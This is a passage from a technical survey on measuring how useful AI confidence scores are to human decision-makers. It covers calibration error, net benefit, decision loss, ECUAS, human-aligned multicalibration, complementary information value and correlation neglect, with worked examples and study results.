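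Suppose B's developer relabels the lower group from 0.90 to 0.70. The label is still too high, since only 45% of those answers are right, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.103. But a literal user now sees a 30% chance of error, above the 25% threshold, so they check the 300 answers. Their total cost is 440, the same as the ideal user's, and correcting the remaining miscalibration would not reduce it.

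In a choice between accepting and checking, miscalibration costs something only if the stated and the true chance of error lie on opposite sides of the user's threshold. If they do, the loss per answer is

$$\text{cost of an accepted error} \times |\,\text{true chance of error} - \text{threshold}\,|$$

For B's original labels, this is 4 × (0.55 − 0.25) = 1.2 per answer, or 360 over 300 answers, which is the signal's entire value. The formula doesn't include the stated confidence, so once a label is on the wrong side of the threshold, its distance from the threshold doesn't change the result.

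Too little confidence can be just as costly. If the developer corrected the lower group's label to 0.45 but labelled the 700 better answers 0.70, a literal user would check all 1,000 answers and pay 1,000, more than they would pay with no signal.

In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days and 60% on the other half, while the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing from the miscalibration, because they would act the same way on the corrected figures.

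A small shift in the scores can also make every decision wrong. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, which all stay dry, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make them perfectly calibrated. Yet someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will carry it on every dry day and on none of the wet ones.

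### Net benefit

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced a measure for medical statistics that includes the threshold, because the usual measures of accuracy leave out clinical consequences and full decision analyses often need extra data. They start from the *threshold probability*, the chance of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, and assume that it reflects how the patient weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment. For example, a patient who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer considers one missed cancer as bad as nine needless biopsies.

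*Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* writes the resulting *net benefit* as

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and $p_t$ the threshold probability. For AI signals, a true positive is a wrong answer that the user checks and a false positive is a right answer that the user checks. Someone who checks B's lower group, with a threshold of 25%, has 165 true and 135 false positives among 1,000 answers. The net benefit is 0.165 − 0.135 × ⅓ = 0.12, which is as good as catching 12 errors in every 100 answers without a single false alarm.

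This agrees with the earlier calculation. Catching an error saves 4 and costs 1, so each catch is worth 3 on balance, and a net benefit of 0.12 corresponds to 0.12 × 3 × 1,000 = 360. Checking nothing has a net benefit of 0, and checking everything has a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.8 × ⅓ = −0.067, which is worse. The maximum net benefit is the base rate, 0.20, which corresponds to the 600 that a perfect signal is worth.

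Net benefit assumes that users take predicted probabilities at face value. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a case counts as positive if its predicted probability reaches the threshold. None of B's original scores implies a chance of error as high as 25%, so its net benefit at that threshold is 0, although its AUROC is 0.83. With an error cost of 8 and a threshold of 12.5%, B's net benefit is still 0, while checking everything has a net benefit of 0.086. A *decision curve* plots these values over a range of thresholds, showing which users would do better with the model than by checking everything or checking nothing.

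*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a real choice of this kind. Nam and colleagues compared two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model was better at separating patients with cancer from those without, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 against 0.61 for the other model, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. These results don't show whether the better separation outweighs the miscalibration. Net benefit accounts for both in a single number at each threshold.

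### The worst case over all users

Developers often don't know their users' thresholds, so theorists have asked what can be guaranteed to a user who takes confidence signals literally, whatever the stakes. They express the guarantee in terms of *regret*, which is how much more a person could have gained, in hindsight, by following a different policy.

*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of regret. *External regret* compares a person's results with those of the best single action taken every time. *Swap regret* compares them with the results of consistently replacing one action with another, as in "whenever I accepted, I should have checked". Hartline and colleagues also let the replacement depend on the confidence score, as in "whenever the score was 0.90, I should have checked".

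The literal user of B who loses 8 from an error shows the difference. They accept everything and pay 1,600. The best single action would have been to check everything for 1,000, so their external regret is 600. The best response to each score would have cost 580, so their swap regret by score is 1,020. (For the user who loses 4, a swap that depends only on the action finds no regret at all, because this user takes the same action at both scores. A swap by score finds 360.)

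Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s that scores are perfectly calibrated if and only if no literal user has swap regret, whatever the decision. If answers scored 0.90 are right 90% of the time, the literal user already has the correct probability and can't do better by changing their response. If those answers are right less often, a possible user whose threshold lies between the true frequency and 0.90 would have done better with a different response.

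Hu and Wu turn this theorem into a measure. For one decision problem, they compute how much a literal user would gain from seeing the true frequency behind each score instead of the score itself. The *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest such gain over all decision problems whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The limit on payoffs only sets the unit, since doubling every payoff would double the loss.

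They also give a simpler quantity $L$ that is never more than CDL and never less than half of it. If $p$ is the stated confidence, $q$ the true frequency of right answers at that confidence, and $\mu$ the confidence above which a user accepts an answer, then

$$L = \sup_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-\mu)_+\,\mathbf{1}[p \le \mu] + (\mu - q)_+\,\mathbf{1}[p > \mu]\bigr]$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term covers good answers that the user needlessly rejects, and the second covers bad answers that the user accepts. For signal B, $L$ is 0.135, so the CDL is between 0.135 and 0.27. A user with a $\mu$ just under 0.90 loses almost exactly 0.135 per answer, in units of the cost of an error. With the lower group at 0.70, $L$ falls to 0.075. Our user with a threshold of 25% loses nothing in that case, but someone who checks only above a 40% chance of error would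 still accept the 300 bad answers.

### How CDL relates to other measures

Hu and Wu prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

A low ECE therefore protects every literal user, but the ECE can be high without anyone losing much. Suppose that an AI's confidence is spread evenly between 10% and 100% and that every figure is 10 points too high. The ECE is then 0.10. But any one user is misled only by answers whose stated confidence is just above their threshold and whose actual accuracy is below it. These are about one in nine answers, and their accuracy is on average only 5 points below the threshold. The CDL is between 0.010 and 0.011, about a tenth of the ECE.

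The upper limit applies to the forecaster who says 50.01% and 49.99%. If a right decision pays 1 and a wrong one 0, the literal user gets 0 where corrected forecasts would bring 1, so the loss is 1 and the ECE is 0.5. (Hartline and colleagues state the upper bound without the factor of 2, but their own example needs it.)

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) introduced *U-calibration*, which takes the maximum of external regret instead. External regret is how much worse the literal user does than if every score had been the AI's overall accuracy. In the running example, that constant score is signal A, so B's U-calibration error is the most a literal user could lose by seeing B instead of A.

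U-calibration, which measures whether a score can leave a literal user worse off than a constant figure would, is a weaker requirement than calibration. Hu and Wu give the example of a miscalibrated forecaster who says 25% on days when it never rains and 75% on days when it always rains. The U-calibration error is 0, because no literal user would do better with a constant 50%. The CDL, which measures how much of a score's value a literal user can miss, is above 0 because some users would gain from hearing 0% and 100% instead.

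Kleinberg and colleagues also show that optimising forecasts for a single scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low regret for every possible user. Roth and Shi, and then Hu and Wu, studied forecasters who make a series of predictions while an opponent picks the outcomes. Such a forecaster can reduce every user's swap regret faster than any forecaster could reduce ECE, so in this setting low ECE requires more accuracy than users need.

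### Estimating the loss from limited data

All of these calculations require the true accuracy at each score. This is easy to estimate for signal B, because 300 answers share the score 0.90, and the standard error of their 45% accuracy is about 3 percentage points. But many signals give almost every answer its own score, such as 0.9037, so the observed accuracy at each of those scores comes from a single answer and is either 0 or 1.

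*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that more data does not solve this problem. Its example is a perfectly calibrated signal whose scores are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. In any finite sample, practically no two scores are the same, so someone with hindsight could replace each score with the outcome that followed it. The CDL computed on the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is 0.

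In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) describe this as a conflict between two requirements. A measure is *actionable* if a low value guarantees that people can rely on the scores for decisions, and *testable* if one can estimate it from a finite sample. They find that ECE is actionable but often not testable. Distance from calibration, which measures how far one would have to move the scores to make them calibrated, is testable but not actionable. In the example with 50.01% and 49.99%, this distance is only 0.01 percentage points, yet all the umbrella decisions are wrong.

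Rossellini and colleagues propose a *cutoff calibration error*, which assesses calibration over intervals of scores rather than at each exact score. It is testable, but Bairaktari and colleagues point out that it limits regret only relative to replacing the scores with new ones that keep the same order. That would cover signal B, whose corrected labels, 0.95 and 0.45, keep the original order, but not a signal whose higher scores belong to the worse answers.

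Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can fully meet both requirements for people who act on the exact score. They instead have the user round the score to a coarse grid and act on the rounded figure. The *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL) is a close relative of CDL computed on scores rounded in the same way, using a grid whose steps are about as large as the resulting loss. If the SCDL is known, a user who rounds this way has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL.

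The estimation error of SCDL shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/2}\log T$, where $T$ is the number of marked answers. For ECE with a suitable number of groups, it shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. SCDL's rate is better for very large samples, but with 10,000 answers the expressions are 0.09 for SCDL and 0.05 for ECE, and both leave out constant factors. For samples of ordinary size, the case for SCDL therefore depends on the experiments, where its estimates varied less than those of the other measures in most settings. Unlike the cutoff error, SCDL also still tracked swap regret when the best replacement changed the order of the scores.

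*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims that another measure, rankECE, has both properties. If the impossibility proof applies, rankECE must also relax one of them.

Zhang and colleagues showed their census workers messages like "9 times out of 10". A developer can verify that kind of message far more easily than "90.37%", and few decisions depend on the extra digits.

### Averaging over users with ECUAS

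The worst case may apply only to a hypothetical user. Estienne and colleagues instead average the cost over users with different stakes. They set the cost of accepting a wrong answer to 1 and the cost of rejecting any answer to $\gamma$, which was 0.25 in our example. A literal user rejects an answer if its stated chance of error, $u$, exceeds $\gamma$. The *expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems* (ECUAS) averages this user's cost over all values of $\gamma$.

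The parameter $n$ determines how much each $\gamma$ counts, through weights proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$. With $n=1$ all values count equally. Users with $\gamma$ below $u$ reject the answer and pay $\gamma$, and the others accept it and pay 1 if it is wrong. For free text, where the number of possible answers is practically unlimited, adding up these payments gives

$$\text{cost}_1 = \int_0^u 2\gamma\,d\gamma + \int_u^1 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}]\,d\gamma = u^2 + 2(1-u)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}]$$

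Estienne and colleagues observe that ECUAS with $n=1$ follows similar trends to the Brier score. For free text, it exactly equals the Brier score plus the AI's error rate, because the penalty is $u^2$ for a right answer, which is its Brier score, and $(1-u)^2 + 1$ for a wrong one, which is its Brier score plus 1. It therefore always ranks two signals on the same answers in the same order as the Brier score does. The Brier score measures the average loss of literal users when all rejection costs are equally common.

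With $n=0$, small values of $\gamma$ count most. These belong to users for whom an error is far worse than a rejection, so confident errors become very expensive:

$$\text{cost}_0 = u - \ln(u)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}]$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 receives a penalty of 4.6 with $n=0$ and 1.98 with $n=1$. As $n$ grows, the penalty approaches 1 and ECUAS approaches the plain error rate, which ignores confidence. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

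Signal A has an ECUAS of 0.360 with $n=1$ and 0.522 with $n=0$. Signal B is worse in both cases, at 0.369 and 0.578. Correcting B's labels to 0.95 and 0.45 lowers these values to 0.308 and 0.403. The average literal user is therefore slightly better off with A's constant score than with B as it stands, and much better off with B after relabelling.

The derivation also requires that, for free text, $u$ be the probability that the answer's *meaning* is wrong. If an AI splits its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10", each wording has a lower probability than the meaning they share, and a user who applied Chow's rule to the probability of one wording would reject good answers. Estienne and colleagues see this as an explanation for earlier findings that scores computed over meanings work better than scores computed over exact wordings.

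### How often the metrics disagree

Estienne and colleagues compared three confidence scores for seven language models: the probability of the generated text, the probability that the model labels its own answer true, and a percentage that the model writes. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from TriviaQA, where people marked the answers to 455 questions.

Their tables contain 14 combinations of model and question set. The best method under ECUAS with $n=0$ differs from the best under AUROC in 2 of them, under ECE in 6 and under AURC in 6. Changing $n$ from 0 to 1 changes the best method under ECUAS in 4.

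These counts mix two effects, because models often gave different answers when they also had to state a percentage. Estienne and colleagues warn against comparing AUROC or ECE across different answers, which they liken to comparing two systems on two different datasets. The other two methods score the same answers. Between those two, ECUAS with $n=0$ and AUROC rank the same one higher in all 14 combinations, while ECE gives a different ranking from ECUAS in 6 and AURC does in 4. AUGRC, the metric of Traub and colleagues, would also match ECUAS every time, because it gives the same order as AUROC when accuracy is equal. On this data, a developer choosing between the two methods would have made the same choice with or without calibration in the metric.

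ECUAS reflects relabelling, but ranking metrics do not. Estienne and colleagues recalibrated the image classifier VGG19 on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Its ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.04. Its ECUAS with $n=0$ fell from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where a system that always outputs the overall class frequencies scores 1. AURC got slightly worse, from 0.082 to 0.092, even though the classifier went from nearly useless to quite useful for a literal user who fears errors.

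### Should a metric include calibration?

Estienne and colleagues call it a major flaw that AURC ignores calibration, since people can't easily interpret a confidence score that doesn't reflect the probability of being right. Traub and colleagues make the opposite complaint about the Brier score and other *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected result to someone who states the true probability. In their view, including calibration dilutes the focus on ranking, and the result under a proper scoring rule can get worse even when the ranking improves. This happens with signals A and B under the Brier score, and also under ECUAS, at least with $n=0$ and $n=1$.

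AUGRC and ECUAS each give one number for the whole system, answers and scores together, without fixing a single threshold. AUGRC averages over levels of coverage, regardless of which score marks each level. ECUAS averages over costs and assumes that users compare the stated score with their own cost. The two metrics therefore model thresholds set by different people.

Suppose first that the designer sets it, and that an error costs 8. From a record of marked answers, the designer sees that B's lower group is wrong 55% of the time and attaches a warning to every answer in that group. If users check only the answers with a warning, the total cost with B is 580. With A, the best policy is to check everything, which costs 1,000. Users never see the number 0.90, so changing it to 0.02 would make no difference. AUROC and AUGRC correctly rank B above A here, while the Brier score and ECUAS wrongly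 rank A higher.

Now suppose the software shows the score and a literal reader sets the threshold. The cost is 1,600 with B and still 1,000 with A, so the Brier score and ECUAS give the right comparison and the ranking metrics give the wrong one. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metric, ECUAS, may not be appropriate if the user plans to find the best threshold from data and doesn't need scores that can be read as probabilities.

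So the dispute depends largely on who sets the threshold. In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a designer with enough marked answers to choose a good threshold can usually relabel the scores too. After relabelling, B is better than A for both kinds of user and on every metric that distinguishes them. A developer can therefore choose a method by how well it ranks answers, relabel its scores, and then test calibration if people will see the numbers.

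Even if the designer chooses the threshold for a warning well, calibrated numbers have the advantage of letting each reader apply their own threshold. Checking only the answers with a warning, which are B's lower group, is best for anyone who loses between 1.8 and 20 from an error. A reader who loses 25 and follows this policy has a total loss of 1,175, counting both checks and errors. If they saw the corrected score of 0.95 on the other answers, they would know that a 5% chance of error is too high for them and check everything, which would reduce the total to 1,000. A reader who loses only 1.5 from an error has a total loss of about 353 if they obey the warnings and 300 if they ignore them, and could tell from the corrected score of 0.45 that ignoring them is better.

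## Theory: why the signal must add to what the person already knows

Signal B was worth 360 to an ideal user who lost 4 from each accepted error, because without it this user couldn't tell the 300 doubtful answers from the other 700. Now suppose the user knows the subject and would check the same 300 answers anyway. Their total loss is then 440 with or without the signal, so the signal is worth nothing to them, even though its AUROC is still 0.83. To someone who would notice half of the doubtful answers unprompted, it would be worth 180.

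To find out what a signal adds, one therefore has to know what the person would have thought or done without it.

### How calibrated confidence can mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider someone who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's confidence. They call this person rational if an increase in either their own confidence or the AI's never makes them less willing to accept an answer. Such a policy is called *monotone*.

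They prove that in infinitely many situations, every monotone policy is worse than the best possible one, even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is also a sound guide. For example, suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 80% or 50%. Before seeing this figure, the person feels either confident or doubtful about the answer.

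| | AI confidence 80% | AI confidence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader doubtful** | 250 answers, 96% right | 400 answers, 40% right |
| **Reader confident** | 250 answers, 64% right | 100 answers, 90% right |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 400 of the 500 answers it gives 80% confidence are right, as are 250 of the 500 it gives 50%. The reader's own confidence is also informative, because 71% of the answers they feel confident about are right, against 62% of the others. With the earlier losses of 4 for an error and 1 for a check, the reader should accept answers that are more than 75% likely to be right. The best policy is to accept the groups in which 96% and 90% of answers are right and check the rest, for a total loss of 730.

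A monotone reader can't follow this policy. If they accept an 80% answer they doubt, they must also accept an 80% answer they feel confident about, and only 64% of those are right. Their best option is to accept everything except the 400 answers that they doubt and that have low AI confidence, for a total loss of 840.

This pattern could arise if many of the answers in the 64% group were popular misconceptions that the reader believes and that are also common in the AI's training data. The 80% figure is correct as an average over all the answers labeled with it, but wrong for each of the two groups the reader can tell apart.

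A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can occur even if the AI's confidence is the exact probability given everything the AI can observe. The person's confidence also depends on things the AI can't observe, so two cases that look the same to the AI can look different to the person.

### Human alignment and multicalibration

The property missing from the example is *human alignment*. It holds if an outcome is at least as likely whenever both the AI's confidence and the person's own confidence in it are higher. If $h$ is the person's confidence and $b$ the AI's, then

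$$P(\text{right}\mid h, b) \le P(\text{right}\mid h', b') \quad\text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

The example violates this twice. When the AI's confidence is 80%, the answers the reader feels confident about are right less often than the others. Also, among the answers the reader feels confident about, accuracy is lower where the AI's confidence is higher.

If alignment holds, at least one monotone policy is optimal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if the violations are no larger than $\alpha$, some monotone policy comes close to the optimum. With our costs, the shortfall is at most $5.5\alpha$ per answer. This bound is loose. The largest violation in the example is 0.32, so the bound is 1.76 per answer, but the actual shortfall is 0.11.

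One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be calibrated within each of several groups at once. Researchers on algorithmic fairness introduced it to make scores equally trustworthy for different groups of people. Here the groups are the levels of the reader's own confidence, so a score of $b$ must mean that a share $b$ of the answers is right at every level $h$:

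$$P(\text{right}\mid h, b) = b \quad\text{for every } h \text{ and } b$$

Alignment follows immediately, because a higher score now means a higher chance of being right, whatever the reader thought beforehand.

In the example, instead of 80% and 50%, the software would show the doubtful reader 96% and 40% and the confident reader 64% and 90%. This reverses the order of the scores for the confident reader but not the doubtful one, which a relabelling based only on the AI's scores couldn't do. Anyone who accepts answers above 75% now follows the best policy and pays 730. The ECE stays at 0, so it doesn't reflect the improvement, but the AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.78.

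To do this, the software has to collect the reader's stated confidence before it shows its own. The developer also needs enough marked answers at each level of human confidence, including levels that people rarely report. The reader must not adjust the new score for their own opinion, because the score already takes that opinion into account. Someone who sees 64% and accepts the answer because they feel confident about it is counting their own confidence twice.

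### Recorded predictions on four tasks

To see whether alignment matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed a public dataset of people's predictions with AI advice. Participants dated paintings, detected sarcasm in online comments, recognised American cities in photographs, and judged incomes from census data, a task Zhang and colleagues also used. They stated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's confidence. The analysis covers 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States, who were all told that the AI was 80% accurate.

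The researchers divided the participants' initial confidence into three levels and the AI's into eight, then calculated how often the outcome occurred in each combination. The cities task had only one violation of alignment. The census task had the worst alignment, with a maximum violation of 0.298, compared with 0.058 in the paintings task. The ECE values for these two tasks were much closer, at 0.109 and 0.084, so ECE barely reflected the difference in alignment.

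People did better with the AI's advice than without it on all four tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone only on the cities task. The researchers measured performance by how well participants' confidence separated the two outcomes. With advice, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.727 to 0.820 for paintings, where the AI alone scored 0.867, and from 0.773 to 0.799 for the census task, where the AI alone scored 0.800.

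These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. The AI was barely better than the participants on the census task, so they had less to gain from its advice, regardless of alignment. Each task also had only about 32 items, or about four for each level of AI confidence, so a few unusual items could have produced the violations. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution because they compared different tasks instead of varying alignment within one task. A later card-game experiment did vary it within one task.

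The data support one of their assumptions more directly. Higher AI confidence raised participants' confidence more, whatever they had thought at first. This happened even on the tasks where higher AI confidence did not always mean the outcome was more likely.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Monotone policies also matter because they are easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies someone who starts without knowing when to trust the AI and learns from the outcomes of their decisions. If this person has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, there are 40 combinations, and without alignment the right decision in one doesn't determine the right decision in the others. Under perfect alignment, the person only has to learn, for each of their four confidence levels, how confident the AI must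 be before they should follow it.

The paper measures the difference by expected regret, here the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ decisions. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ levels of human confidence and $|\mathcal{B}|$ levels of AI confidence, the two results are, up to constant factors,

$$\text{without alignment: at least } \sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{B}|\,T}, \qquad \text{with perfect alignment: at most } \sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,T\log T}$$

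The first expression applies to the hardest case a learner might face. The second does not depend on how many levels of confidence the AI uses, and for long enough sequences of decisions the researchers can also remove its dependence on $|\mathcal{H}|$. The second expression is much smaller than the first only if the AI uses many confidence levels. After 1,000 decisions, the first is 1.2 times the second with ten levels and 3.8 times with a hundred.

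These results depend on the learner finding out the truth every time, whatever they decided. That is realistic for a trader who can follow a stock without buying it, but less realistic for someone reading AI answers, who may never discover that an answer they accepted unchecked was wrong.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested their algorithm on the four tasks and on data from the card-game experiment. It had lower regret than an algorithm that learned each combination separately, except on the census task. Alignment was imperfect in these data, but at a given level of human confidence the outcome mostly became more likely as the AI's confidence rose, which is all the algorithm requires. The test shows that alignment makes the problem easier, but it doesn't show that people would solve it, because the learners were algorithms.

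### Agent-complementary information value

Alignment describes whether a person can use a signal sensibly, but not how much they stand to gain. A signal can be perfectly aligned and tell its reader nothing new. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, therefore define the *agent-complementary information value* (ACIV), the gain from adding a signal $V$ to the decisions $D$ that people already make:

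$$\text{ACIV}(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

Here $R$ is the average payoff of an ideal user who sees only the information in the brackets. Signal B has an ACIV of 0 for the reader who already checks the 300 doubtful answers, although its value of information is 360.

A signal can also be worth more when combined with what the person already knows than it is alone. In the example with the confident and doubtful reader, an ideal user who sees only the AI's confidence pays 900, while checking everything would cost 1,000, so the signal alone is worth 100. The reader's confidence alone is worth nothing, because neither of its two levels reaches the 75% needed to accept an answer. An ideal user who knows both pays 730, so the signal adds 270 to the reader's opinion, almost three times its value alone.

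*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same effect. One patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. Suppose they err independently. If one gives a warning and the other's judgment is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both give a warning, the chance is 83%, so two sources that are useless alone could be valuable together.

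Estimating ACIV requires a record of people's decisions, the signal and the true outcomes. Guo and colleagues train one statistical model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal together. For each case, they find the best action according to each model and look up the payoff it would have produced. The ACIV is the average difference between the two payoffs.

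This works because information that people use should show up in their decisions, as *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) explains. But if the record contains only "accepted" or "checked", it doesn't show how sure the person was, so a signal that repeats their doubts may look new. The estimate also values people's decisions as if they were put to the best possible use, so someone who was reliably wrong would count as well informed.

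#### Three applications

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or faked. The AI's predictions alone carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, while unaided people's decisions carried about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still carried only about 30%. In their earlier paper, Guo and colleagues traced part of the gap to particular features of the videos. Of these, a flickering face could have added the most to unaided people's decisions, and the AI already made good use of it.

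To test this directly, Guo and colleagues asked 421 online participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two AI models. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on an altered scale. The first model used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The second used only the four that people could understand. Both models were off by about 14% on average, but the first had the higher ACIV. It could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own estimates, compared with 2.0 points for the second.

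People's errors fell by 6.24 percentage points with the first model and 5.96 with the second. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and it seems to come from one condition, in which the software highlighted the facts that gave the model information people lacked. In that condition, errors fell by 6.94 points with the first model and 5.31 with the second. If the groups were of similar size, errors in the other two conditions fell slightly more with the second model, by about 6.3 points compared with 5.9. New information in a prediction may therefore help little unless people can see which part is new.

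Guo and colleagues also calculated ACIV for the paintings, sarcasm, cities and census tasks, using squared error as the loss. The last column of the table shows the actual improvement divided by the ACIV.

| Task | ACIV | Reduction in people's squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |
| Paintings | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |

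They conclude that ACIV predicts how much people improve. It correctly ranks the paintings task first and the sarcasm task second, but it ranks the census task above the cities task, and people gained more on cities. Alignment could explain the exception. The cities task was the best aligned of the four and the census task the worst, and people realised the largest share of the possible gain on cities and the smallest on census. With only four tasks this may be a coincidence, but it suggests measuring both how much a signal adds and whether people can use it by following a monotone policy.

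### Counting the same evidence twice

Unlike an ideal user, real people can make worse decisions after seeing a signal, because they may mistake old information for new. Suppose a doctor sees a worrying X-ray, and an AI that has analysed the same X-ray also reports a high risk. The doctor may take this as independent confirmation, although both opinions rest on the same image. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

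Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates a quantity from a number of equally informative facts. The AI gives an estimate based on facts of its own, some of which the person already knows. The *overlap* $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's facts that the person knows. The person understands how precise both estimates are but treats them as independent. Let $p$ be the amount of general background knowledge, measured in facts, $h$ the number of facts the person has about the case, and $a$ the number the AI has. If each fact alone would give an expected squared error of 1, the person's expected squared error is

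$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda a}{T^2}, \qquad T = p + h + a$$

The first term would be the whole error if the AI's facts were all new to the person. The second is the error added when the person already knows some of them. Without the AI, the error is $1/(p+h)$.

The table applies the formula to a person with 100 facts about the case, background knowledge equivalent to another 100, and an overlap of 80%. It sets the person's error when working alone to 100. The ideal user knows the overlap and allows for it.

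| Facts the AI uses | Of these, known to the person | Ideal user with AI | Person who neglects overlap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99.8 | 102.5 | 182 |
| 40 | 32 | 98.9 | 105.6 | 143 |
| 100 | 80 | 94.7 | 102.2 | 100 |
| 125 | 100 | 88.9 | 99.4 | 89 |

The AI with 40 facts is better than the one with 10, both on its own and for the ideal user, but a person who neglects the overlap does worse with the 40-fact AI. That person gives a more precise estimate more weight, and so counts more of their own facts twice. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some similar losses, a person's actual gain equals the ideal user's gain minus a penalty for misusing the AI. With 40 facts, the ideal user gains about 1 and the penalty is more than 6.

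The AI makes this person worse off than working alone if two conditions hold:

- the person already knows more than half of the AI's facts ($\lambda > \tfrac{1}{2}$), and
- the AI is not precise enough to make up for it ($a < (p+h)(2\lambda-1)$, which is 120 facts in the example).

Differentiating the formula also shows that a *better* AI does more harm than a weaker one with the same overlap when $\lambda > \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $a$ is below $(p+h)(2\lambda-1)/(2\lambda+1)$, or about 46 facts here. If the overlap is less than half, the person always gains. For example, if they knew only 16 of the AI's 40 facts, their error would fall to 94.4.

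Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends more on the field of work than on the particular AI, because a more capable model that draws on the same sources will find known and new facts in about the same proportion. New kinds of data, such as readings from a new sensor, could reduce the overlap. They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that help people avoid counting shared evidence twice. Their theoretical model has not been tested in its own experiment and relies on earlier studies of correlation neglect, including laboratory work by Enke and Zimmermann. It concerns estimates of a quantity, so its thresholds don't apply directly to a confidence score.

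### How rational the reader has to be

These theories require very different things of the reader. In the example with the confident and doubtful reader, a literal user who goes by the AI's figure alone loses 900. The best monotone policy loses 840, and an ideal user who knows how often the answers in each group are right loses 730. ACIV assumes the ideal user, so it is an upper limit on what people could gain rather than a forecast.

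Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume less about the user. Their rational user only has to be monotone, meaning that higher confidence, whether the user's own or the AI's, never makes them less likely to accept an answer. The ideal user in the example is not rational in this sense, because they accept an 80% answer when they feel doubtful and check it when they feel confident. Anyone who knew the frequencies would be right to do the same. Alignment removes this conflict, but it doesn't guarantee that a monotone user will choose the right thresholds.

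Amin and colleagues model a person who makes only one mistake and otherwise reasons perfectly. Real people may make several mistakes, and these can partly cancel out. Suppose the person who neglects overlap also distrusts the AI that has 40 facts, and weights its estimate as if it had only 10. Their error is then 99.1, slightly lower than without the AI, whereas trusting it fully would have raised the error to 105.6.

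## Experiments that change how high or low the confidence numbers are

If one of a user's mistakes can offset another, a developer might improve decisions by deliberately displaying the wrong confidence. The display could overstate confidence to people who rely on the AI too little and understate it to people who rely on it too much. To test this, researchers have to change the numbers while keeping the AI's answers the same. The idea assumes that people respond to the numbers.

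### Showing or hiding the number

In the census experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed the confidence message to only half of their 72 workers. After 20 practice cases, each worker predicted 40 incomes and learned after each prediction whether they and the model had been right. The researchers drew eight cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%. This made uncertain cases more common than usual, so the model was right only 75% of the time.

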